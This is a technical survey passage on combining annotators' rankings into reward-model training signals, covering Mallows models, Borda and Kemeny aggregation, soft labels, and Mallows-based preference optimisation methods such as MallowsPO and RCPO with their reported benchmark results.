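The Borda order also depends on which responses the annotators see. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B and 40% prefer B to A. A has the better average rank, 1.4 against 1.6. Now a developer adds B′, a near-copy of B that everyone considers slightly worse. The majority ranks them A, B, B′ and the minority ranks them B, B′, A. The averages become 1.8 for A, 1.6 for B and 2.6 for B′, so B moves into first place even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

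With 200 annotators, the estimated θ is 0.29. No annotator gave the ranking B, A, B′, yet its posterior probability under the MMS is about ten billion times that of A, B, B′. A would stay first after B′ is added only if more than two thirds of annotators preferred A. With a second near-copy, the threshold would be three quarters. This problem could easily arise in practice because language models often give similar responses to the same prompt.

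Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the majority in this example claimed to prefer B′ to B, the average ranks would be 1.8 for A, 2.0 for B′ and 2.2 for B, and A would win again.

A developer can weaken the effect of near-copies by removing them before annotation. The reward model's internal representation may have a similar effect because, as Dong and colleagues point out, it determines which responses the model can distinguish. If the model treats B and B′ as the same response, only comparisons with A are informative, and A wins 60% of them and gets the higher score. But a coarse representation also discards real differences. In experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot responses, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest loss at an intermediate level of detail.

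The Kemeny order and other rules based on pairwise majorities would keep A first when B′ is added, but pairwise majorities can form a cycle. Suppose three equal groups rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Dong and colleagues use pooled preferences like these to show that no set of scores can match all three majorities. Each response has an average rank of 2, so the MMS estimates θ as zero and models the three groups' firm preferences as random noise.

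Rankings also don't record how strongly people feel. In the admissions example, mentioning the grant could benefit students more overall, but the rankings show only that most users would rather see something else. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) measures strength by how long people take to choose, assuming that stronger preferences lead to faster choices. On synthetic data and choices between earlier and later rewards, this removed a bias that remained when the analysis used only the choices. The method would be harder to apply to long responses because the time measured would include reading.

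### Alternatives to a single consensus

Some methods still produce one reward but combine the groups differently. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, M, B and 40% rank them B, M, A. Borda puts A first, with an average rank of 1.8 against 2.0 for M. A rule that judges each response by the group that likes it least would choose M, because neither group ranks it last.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared this minimum rule with the average, the maximum and an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups the model has served poorly. The groups were countries in an opinion survey. With two of the paper's reward measures, the adaptive rule reached a fairness score of about 0.99, where 1 means that all groups receive equal rewards. But the rule switches to a plain average whenever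 the score is at least 0.9, so by then it was probably mostly averaging. The score also measures only equality, so a model that serves every group equally badly would get a perfect score.

*Beyond Kemeny Medians* (Clémençon and Irurozki, 2026) proposes keeping several orders. Its consensus ranking distribution divides the possible rankings into regions and represents each region by a central order and its share of the population. The information lost, called distortion, is the smallest average Kendall distance needed to turn the original distribution of rankings into this summary. In the 60/40 example, the single order A, B, C, D gives a distortion of 0.4 × 6, or an average of 2.4 reversed pairs per annotator. Keeping both orders, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, reduces the distortion to zero.

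Their algorithm, COAST, builds the regions as a decision tree. It starts with one order for everybody and repeatedly splits the rankings by questions such as "Is A above B?" In the example, this question alone separates the two camps exactly. More splits reduce the distortion but leave fewer rankings in each region, which makes the estimated shares and central orders less reliable.

Unlike a mixture of Mallows models, this method does not assume a particular pattern of errors, so it has no concentration parameter to estimate. But it gives no way to tell whether an unusual ranking reflects a small group or a mistake. With three annotators per prompt, enough splits would reproduce their three rankings. In a large panel, the method would return the minority's order and its 40% share, and the developer would still have to decide which response the model should give.

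## How can the consensus order and its uncertainty be used to train a reward model?

Annotators rank a different set of responses for every prompt, so a preference dataset has thousands of separate consensus orders, each estimated from only a few rankings. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* involved a much easier estimation problem, because all 15,000 of its rankings were of the same five models. If those rankings had come from 5,000 prompts with three annotators each, there would have been 5,000 orders to estimate, each from only three rankings. To learn more from such data, an analyst has to estimate what the prompts have in common, such as how noisy annotators are and what kinds of response they prefer.

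### Sharing the concentration across prompts

Finding the Borda order for each prompt and then estimating a single θ from all the rankings' distances to those orders overestimates θ, however many prompts there are, because each fitted order partly follows the noise in its own rankings. For example, suppose three annotators compare two responses per prompt and each picks the better one with probability 0.84, which corresponds to θ = 0.83. On average, 86.6% of votes match the majority for their prompt, which gives an estimate of 0.93.

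Averaging over the possible consensus orders, instead of choosing one for each prompt, avoids this bias. The likelihood of θ for all prompts together is then

L(θ) = Π_p (1/n!) Σ_ρ exp(−θ T_p(ρ)) / Z(θ)^N,

where T_p(ρ) is the total distance between ρ and the N rankings of prompt p. In the example, this amounts to asking how often panels are unanimous. If each annotator is right with probability p, that happens at a rate of 1 − 3p(1 − p). A unanimity rate of 59.7% gives p = 0.84, and 1,000 prompts are enough to estimate p with a standard error of about 0.008.

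The method still needs at least two annotators on some prompts, because even millions of single rankings contain no information about θ.

If people agree more on some prompts than on others, a single θ cannot describe them all. A hierarchical model gives each prompt its own θ, drawn from a distribution that the analyst estimates from all the prompts. Suppose that θ is 0.1 for half the prompts and 0.6 for the other half, and that each prompt has four responses. Three identical rankings are 31 times as probable at θ = 0.6 as at θ = 0.1, so a prompt that three people rank identically almost certainly has θ = 0.6. Under this distribution, their ranking is the consensus with probability 0.90, compared with 0.72 when θ is fixed at 0.35.

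A neural network could also predict θ from the text of the prompt. The developer would train it to maximise the same likelihood on prompts with several annotators, then apply it to prompts with only one. No study appears to have tested either idea on preference data.

### A prior order from the reward model

A reward model trained on other prompts can rank the new responses before any annotator sees them. This ranking can be used as the centre of Crispino and Antoniano-Villalobos's conjugate prior, with the weight of N₀ extra annotators. A better centre is the set of expected ranks, because responses with nearly equal scores then get nearly equal prior ranks. The expected rank of response i is 1 plus the sum of the Bradley–Terry probabilities that each other response beats it.

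Suppose three annotators rank four responses A B C D, B A C D and A C B D. The ranks add up to 4 for A, 6 for B, 8 for C and 12 for D. If the prior counts the reward model's order, B A C D, as N₀ extra rankings, each one narrows A's lead over B by 1. A and B tie at N₀ = 2, and B comes first when N₀ is larger. The developer could choose N₀ by testing how well the combined posterior predicts the rankings of held-out annotators.

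The reward model must not have been trained on the prompt in question, or its earlier errors would be counted as new evidence. Even then, a bias that affects all prompts, such as a preference for long responses, would pass into the consensus and then into the next reward model. This use of the prior is only a proposal.

### From the posterior to a training signal

The simplest method is to train the reward model on the Borda order, either by splitting it into pairs or by using a Plackett–Luce loss. Developers already train on merged rankings this way, as OpenAssistant did. However, using only the order discards the posterior's uncertainty.

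Soft labels keep some of it. If q is the probability that A is better than B, the reward model minimises

−q log σ(s_A − s_B) − (1 − q) log σ(s_B − s_A),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). For one pair considered alone, the best score difference is log(q/(1 − q)). A label of 0.5 thus asks for equal scores, and a label of 1 asks for an infinite difference.

The table shows three kinds of label for the panel above, calculated with θ = 0.35 and a uniform prior. The posterior probability is 0.62 for the ranking A B C D, and 0.15 each for A C B D and B A C D.

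| Pair | Share of the three annotators who agree | Probability that the consensus agrees | Probability that a fourth annotator would agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| B over C | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| C over D | 1 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| A over C | 1 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| B over D | 1 | 0.997 | 0.87 |
| A over D | 1 | 0.9999 | 0.95 |

The third column is the posterior pairwise probability. The last column is the MMS probability that an annotator prefers the first response, averaged over the posterior on all 24 possible consensus orders. The vote for C over D was unanimous, but the predicted share of further annotators who would disagree is more than a quarter.

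The two model-based labels are probabilities of different events, and the choice between them affects the scores. If 30 annotators had ranked the responses in the same proportions, matching the consensus label for A over B would require a score difference of 14 instead of 1.6, while the label for a new annotator would rise only from 0.67 to 0.71. A reward model trained on consensus labels would therefore learn large differences just because some panels were large. Labels for a new annotator are better if score differences should reflect how often people prefer one response to another.

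The soft labels that developers have tested all come directly from votes. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, train on the share of annotators who prefer each response. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for the same approach in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where experts persistently disagree. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that annotators can also report probabilities themselves. Whether MMS labels would improve on vote shares is an open question. When a small panel is unanimous, the MMS label is below 1, which should help, but a reward model that learns from many similar prompts already makes some of this correction.

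Vote shares can also form a cycle, as in the earlier example from Dong and colleagues, and then no scores fit them. MMS labels for complete rankings never form a cycle. In that example they are all 0.5, so scores can fit them, but they treat the disagreement as a tie.

Another route, also untested, is to draw orders from the posterior and average a listwise loss over the draws. If the loss splits each order into pairs, this gives the same result as soft labels on average, because every draw contributes one term for each pair. A Plackett–Luce loss uses more of the posterior. Its first term, for example, depends on which response is ranked first, which would be A in 82% of draws, B in 17% and C in 1%. With four responses, a program can sum over all 24 orders instead of sampling.

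Finally, a developer can drop prompts whose consensus is uncertain or collect more rankings for them. The size of the credible set is a poor criterion for short lists. At θ = 0.35, the divided panel above has a 90% credible set of three orders, while a unanimous panel has a set of four because its three most probable orders have a total probability of only 0.896. A rule that kept sets of up to three orders would therefore keep the divided panel and drop the unanimous one. The probability of the top order is a better criterion here, since it is 0.62 for the divided panel and 0.72 for the unanimous one.

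Collecting more rankings helps where the panel was too small. If three more annotators gave the same average ranks, the probability of A B C D would rise from 0.62 to 0.89. Dropping uncertain prompts costs less but removes most near-ties, so the reward model is trained on few pairs of responses that deserve similar scores.

All these routes estimate a consensus first and then train on it. A developer could instead define the consensus as the order of the reward model's own scores and maximise the MMS likelihood directly. The prompts would then share the reward model's parameters, so there would be no separate order to estimate for each one. For known θ, the part of the log-likelihood that depends on the scores is 2θN times

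Σ (r̄_j − r̄_i) [s_i > s_j],

where the sum runs over pairs of responses, r̄ is the average rank, and the bracket is 1 if response i has the higher score and 0 otherwise. Each pair counts in proportion to the gap in average rank, so in the example A over D counts four times as much as A over B. The bracket gives no gradient, so training would have to replace it with a sigmoid. This loss is simple enough to be worth testing, but it would give no posterior for individual prompts.

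### The size of quality differences

A ranking shows that A is better than B but not by how much. The size of the gap matters in reinforcement learning, which maximises average reward, but not when a developer uses the reward model only to pick the best of several responses. Suppose the consensus order is A, B, C, D, and one policy gives A and D half the time each while another always gives C. The first policy has the better average rank, 2.5 against 3. But if A, B and C are all good and D is dangerous, the second policy is clearly better.

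Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, state that a reward should preserve the order of the responses and that differences in reward should reflect the gaps in quality. In their method, a language model compares sampled responses in pairs, and each response's reward is proportional to its number of wins. If the judgements are cyclic, the method first repairs the order with an approximation to Kemeny's rule. Compared with rewards based on the probability that the judging model assigns to its verdict, this method raised results from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on Arena-Hard v2, two benchmarks in which a language model judges answers.

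Win counts reflect only order unless the judgements contain ties or cycles, although Wang and colleagues argue that they also reflect quality gaps. In any consistent ranking of four responses without ties, the wins are 3, 2, 1 and 0, whether the responses are nearly identical or far apart in quality. These counts have the same even spacing that the MMS assumes.

The training algorithm can remove even the information in θ. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, subtracts the average reward of the responses to a prompt and divides by their standard deviation. Four evenly spaced rewards become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whatever the gap between them, so a prompt on which annotators barely agree has as much influence as one on which they agree almost completely. A developer who wants uncertainty to affect training would have to weight the prompts separately.

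Fang and colleagues try to separate average quality from disagreement. A Bradley–Terry model can represent a split vote only by moving the two scores closer together. Their reward model gives each response a mean m and a standard deviation v, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(v_A² + v_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Pairwise data alone cannot fix the scale, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore add two labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low and a high threshold. If the thresholds are −1 and 1 and a response passes them with probabilities 0.933 and 0.5, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation 1.33.

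The method outperformed the alternatives on four datasets with divided preferences. However, the threshold labels came from other reward models and language-model judges, so the recovered scale reflects their outputs rather than the annotators' judgments. Asking people whether each response is acceptable, as well as how they rank it, would supply the missing information more directly.

### MallowsPO

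The closest existing method to training with the MMS is MallowsPO, which Chen and colleagues published in 2024. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023 that trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response y by

h(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the language model gives to y, π_ref(y) is its probability before this training, and β controls how far the model may move. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with h as the score.

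Chen and colleagues derive their loss in three steps. They set the reward of a response to minus its consensus rank. They use the known solution of the reinforcement learning problem to express that reward through h. Then they insert it into the logistic formula for pairs, which they call inconsistent because it does not give the pairwise probabilities of the finished rankings. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

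−log σ(2θ(x) [h(y_w) − h(y_l)]),

where θ(x) is the concentration for prompt x. With 2θ(x) = 1, this is DPO.

Nothing in the loss forces the values of h to be evenly spaced ranks. What remains of the MMS is therefore a Bradley–Terry loss with a separate factor for each prompt. Pairs alone can't determine that factor, because doubling θ(x) and halving the score differences gives the same loss. It has to come from elsewhere, and Chen and colleagues use the language model's uncertainty about its next word. They replace 2θ(x) with

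−c log(H / log k),

where H is the average entropy of the next-word prediction over the two responses, k is the size of the vocabulary, and c makes the average factor across the dataset equal to 1. A prompt with entropy at 10% of the maximum gets a factor 1.43 times that of a prompt at 20%.

This estimate is convenient, but it may not measure human agreement well. A fact can be worded in many ways, which raises the entropy even if everyone agrees on the answer. Chen and colleagues checked the estimate against rankings simulated from a Kendall model, not against annotators' rankings. The estimate is also only relative, so it can't supply the θ that a posterior needs.

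A second version of MallowsPO uses Kendall distance, for which an exact pairwise formula exists. If two responses are s places apart in the consensus and φ = exp(−θ), the better one wins with probability

(s + 1)/(1 − φ^(s+1)) − s/(1 − φ^s).

The paper illustrates the two distances by reversing three items and gives a Spearman distance of 4. The correct value is (3 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 3)² = 8. The error is in the last term and does not affect the method.

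Chen and colleagues used MallowsPO to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on human preferences from Anthropic's HH dialogue dataset. They then had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of a DPO-trained model. The table gives the share of comparisons that MallowsPO won.

| Test prompts | Spearman version, β = 0.1 | Spearman version, β = 0.5 | Kendall version, β = 0.1 | Kendall version, β = 0.5 |
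|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 57.7% | 50.7% | 53.3% | 54.3% |
| Stack Exchange | 54.4% | 55.0% | 55.8% | 61.1% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 53.3% | 56.0% | 54.3% | 56.7% |

MallowsPO won more often than DPO in every setting, though usually by a small margin. Later tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave smaller gains. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate adjusted for answer length rose from 42.6% with DPO to 43.1% with MallowsPO, a difference of less than one standard deviation. Adding the factor to SimPO, a variant of DPO, raised the adjusted win rate from 50.0% to 51.9%.

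In the Llama tests, a reward model ranked five answers per prompt, and the team trained on the best and worst. Only one reward model scored the answers, and it scored each answer once, so the factor cannot have improved the results by modelling disagreement among judges. It may just be a useful way to weight prompts. Chen and colleagues leave open why their method outperforms DPO.

### Ranked Choice Preference Optimization

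Tang and Feng introduced Ranked Choice Preference Optimization in 2025 to train on choices from larger sets. One version uses a Mallows model with a distance called the reverse major index. The distance is the sum of penalties for each pair of neighbours in an annotator's ranking that the consensus puts in the opposite order. In a list of four, the penalty is 3 for the top pair, 2 for the middle pair and 1 for the bottom pair.

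The distance therefore gives more weight to the top places, which Spearman distance does not, but it does not depend on how far a response has moved. If the consensus is A B C D, the rankings B A C D and D A B C both have a distance of 3, while their Spearman distances are 2 and 12. A trainer who considers putting the worst response first much more serious than swapping the best two would prefer Spearman distance.

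The main advantage is a simple formula for choices. If d responses in a set of m are better than response y in the consensus, an annotator chooses y as the best with probability

φ^d / (1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1)).

For four responses and φ = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.53, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.07. Calculating them doesn't require summing over complete rankings. When two responses are compared, the one ranked higher in the consensus wins with probability 1/(1 + φ), however far apart their consensus ranks are.

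For a single best choice y_w, the training loss is

−log φ(x) Σ σ(h(y_i) − h(y_w)),

summed over the other responses. The sum is a smooth count of the responses that the language model scores above the annotator's choice. The factor −log φ(x) again comes from the entropy of the language model. For a top-k list, the loss also penalises neighbours in the wrong order, with the weights described above.

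Tang and Feng generated several answers to each prompt in the UltraFeedback dataset and ranked them with a reward model. They trained three language models and compared the results with those of other methods. The table shows win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 and against an older GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, which has 500 technical problems.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard |
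|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 24.4% | 23.6% |
| DPO | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% |
| DPO on all pairs from the top-two list | 33.0% | 38.5% | 29.6% |
| SimPO | 44.2% | 38.8% | 33.5% |
| Plackett–Luce, top two | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% |
| Mallows, top two | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% |

The Mallows version beats DPO by 13 points without length adjustment but by less than one point with it, so much of the gain probably comes from longer answers. SimPO does better on the adjusted measure. The results for the other two language models are also mixed. With Gemma-2-9B-it, DPO has the higher adjusted score, 58.0% against 55.6%. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the Mallows version leads on both AlpacaEval measures, but SimPO leads on Arena-Hard.

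The two DPO rows are more useful for reward learning. Splitting the top-two list into all its pairs gave clearly worse results than training on a single pair per prompt. Methods that kept the list together did better on most measures, although the Plackett–Luce version scored slightly below ordinary DPO on the length-adjusted measure.

The experiments also tested longer lists from sets of five. The unadjusted win rate was 53.0% for top-two lists, 52.6% for top-three and 51.1% for top-four. With standard errors of 1.7 points, these differences don't establish that shorter lists are better. The rankings came from a reward model that scored every response the same way, so the test also can't show whether people make more mistakes at the bottom of a list.

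MallowsPO and Ranked Choice Preference Optimization both use one preference or list per prompt and a concentration that comes from the language model. Neither computes a posterior over the consensus. Both show that losses derived from Mallows models can train language models well, but neither tests whether using uncertainty about human rankings improves the result.

### Training from ranked lists

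Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, train on whole lists without a probability model for annotators. Their method, f-RPO, raises the scores of responses that rank high and lowers those of responses that rank low. In one version, the loss for four responses is, up to a constant factor,

−0.50 σ(h₁) − 0.25 σ(h₂) + 0.11 σ(h₃) + 0.64 σ(h₄),

where h₁ is the score of the best response. The weights come from giving higher ranks more comparisons and counting a comparison more when the two responses are farther apart in the list.

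Haldar and colleagues tested how well the trained models ordered five responses, using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the correlation was 0.03 before training, 0.100 with DPO on pairs, 0.113 with a Plackett–Luce loss and up to 0.165 with f-RPO. In comparisons of answer quality with the untrained model, the version above won 55–95% of the time across four language models. Tang and Feng's method won 51–83% of the time, and the Plackett–Luce loss won 49–69%.

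Keeping the list together helped, but the choice of loss mattered more. The rankings again came from a reward model, and Haldar and colleagues kept only lists in which neighbouring scores were well separated. This is an example of dropping uncertain prompts, but it also means the experiment provides little evidence about noisy human rankings, in which neighbours are often hard to separate.

How useful a full ranking is compared with a single favourite depends on what the trainer wants to know. Alovisetti and colleagues study how many judgements are needed to recover an order when errors in ordering responses whose utilities differ by less than ε don't count. This criterion suits reward learning because confusing two nearly equal responses does little harm. In the worst case, the number of full rankings needed grows in proportion to V/ε², where V is an upper bound on the noise variance. Separating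 responses with half the utility gap therefore takes four times as many rankings.

If annotators name only their favourite, the number of judgements needed grows as V/(P_min ε²), where P_min is the smallest probability that any response is the favourite. Favourites give almost no information about the place of a response that almost nobody chooses. In the MMS with four responses, the worst response is the favourite with probability 0.12 at θ = 0.1 but only 0.01 at θ = 0.35. By this formula, using favourites alone could require about eight times as many judgements at θ = 0.1 and a hundred times as many at θ = 0.35. These figures are rough because the theory covers models with independent noise and omits constants.

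The extra annotation is needed to order the bottom of the list. The earlier example with three annotators showed that favourites are nearly as good as full rankings for finding the best response. Alovisetti and colleagues assume that annotators keep ranking the same items until the order is clear. A preference dataset has only a few judgements per prompt, so the theory is more useful for choosing what to ask annotators than for deciding how many to use.

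### Uncertainty in the reward model

Even if every consensus order were known exactly, the reward model could still be wrong about a new prompt. Developers commonly measure this uncertainty with an ensemble. They train several reward models, or several output layers on one language model, from different random starting points and calculate the standard deviation of their scores.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares such methods. It gives each response an interval, the average score plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and counts a preference as confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. For example, intervals of 0.9 to 1.5 and 0.1 to 0.7 give a confident preference. A good method should produce confident preferences often when it is right and seldom when it is wrong. The size of the language model and its initial training affected the results most, and starting from a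 model already tuned for reward modelling would have improved much of the earlier work.

Consensus uncertainty and ensemble uncertainty can differ widely on the same prompt. Before anyone has ranked the responses to a new prompt, the consensus posterior under a uniform prior is still uniform, but the members of an ensemble may already agree because they were trained on similar prompts. If three annotators happened to agree on a wrong order, all members of the ensemble would train on the same wrong labels and might agree on that order. More rankings of the same responses reduce consensus uncertainty, but rankings of responses to new prompts do more to reduce ensemble uncertainty.

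The spread of opinion among annotators is different from uncertainty about the consensus order. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures that spread separately from the variance across an ensemble, and lowers the value of an action when either is high. Penalising the spread makes a policy avoid responses on which people disagree, even if a large panel has precisely established the average ranking of those responses.

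Standard reward models provide none of these measures. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that ordinary Bradley–Terry training gives preferences with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 the same hard label. It recommends preserving the difference with the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probability. But the hard label, rather than the logistic formula, removes the difference, so training on soft labels with the usual loss would also preserve it.

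*AERO* (2026) uses an ensemble to choose which pairs to send for labelling and filters out those that seem inherently ambiguous. It separates total uncertainty into the ambiguity of the pair and the disagreement among the ensemble's members. If every member gives A a 50% chance of beating B, the pair is ambiguous, and another label would teach the reward model little. If half the members give A a 95% chance and half give it 5%, the average is also 50%, but a label would show which half is right. The entropy of the average prediction is 1 bit in both cases. The average entropy of the members' individual predictions is also 1 bit in the first case but only 0.29 bits in the second, and the difference of 0.71 bits measures how much the members disagree.

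A consensus posterior could improve this choice by showing whether the pair already has enough annotators. It could also make the ensemble's disagreement include some of the uncertainty about the labels. If each member trained on its own draw from the posterior for every prompt, the orders would differ between members only where the posterior is uncertain. In the worked example, about one member in six would train on an order that puts B above A. This combination is also untested.

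A fully Bayesian method would infer the reward function and its uncertainty directly from all the judgements. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) does this for pairwise preferences, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops. A neural network gives every action a normal distribution of possible rewards. Training favours distributions that make the observed feedback probable and penalises departures from a prior. Each kind of feedback has its own likelihood, so no one has to set their relative weights by hand. In tests on control tasks with simulated feedback, the combined posterior outperformed posteriors inferred from a single kind of feedback.

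Baur and colleagues mention rankings as a possible addition but don't model them. The MMS could supply the likelihood for these rankings, with the consensus set to the order of the sampled rewards. As with the direct loss above, ranks change in jumps when rewards cross, so training would need a smooth approximation. A Plackett–Luce likelihood is already smooth in the rewards and uses their sizes as well as their order, so it is the more natural first choice for this method.
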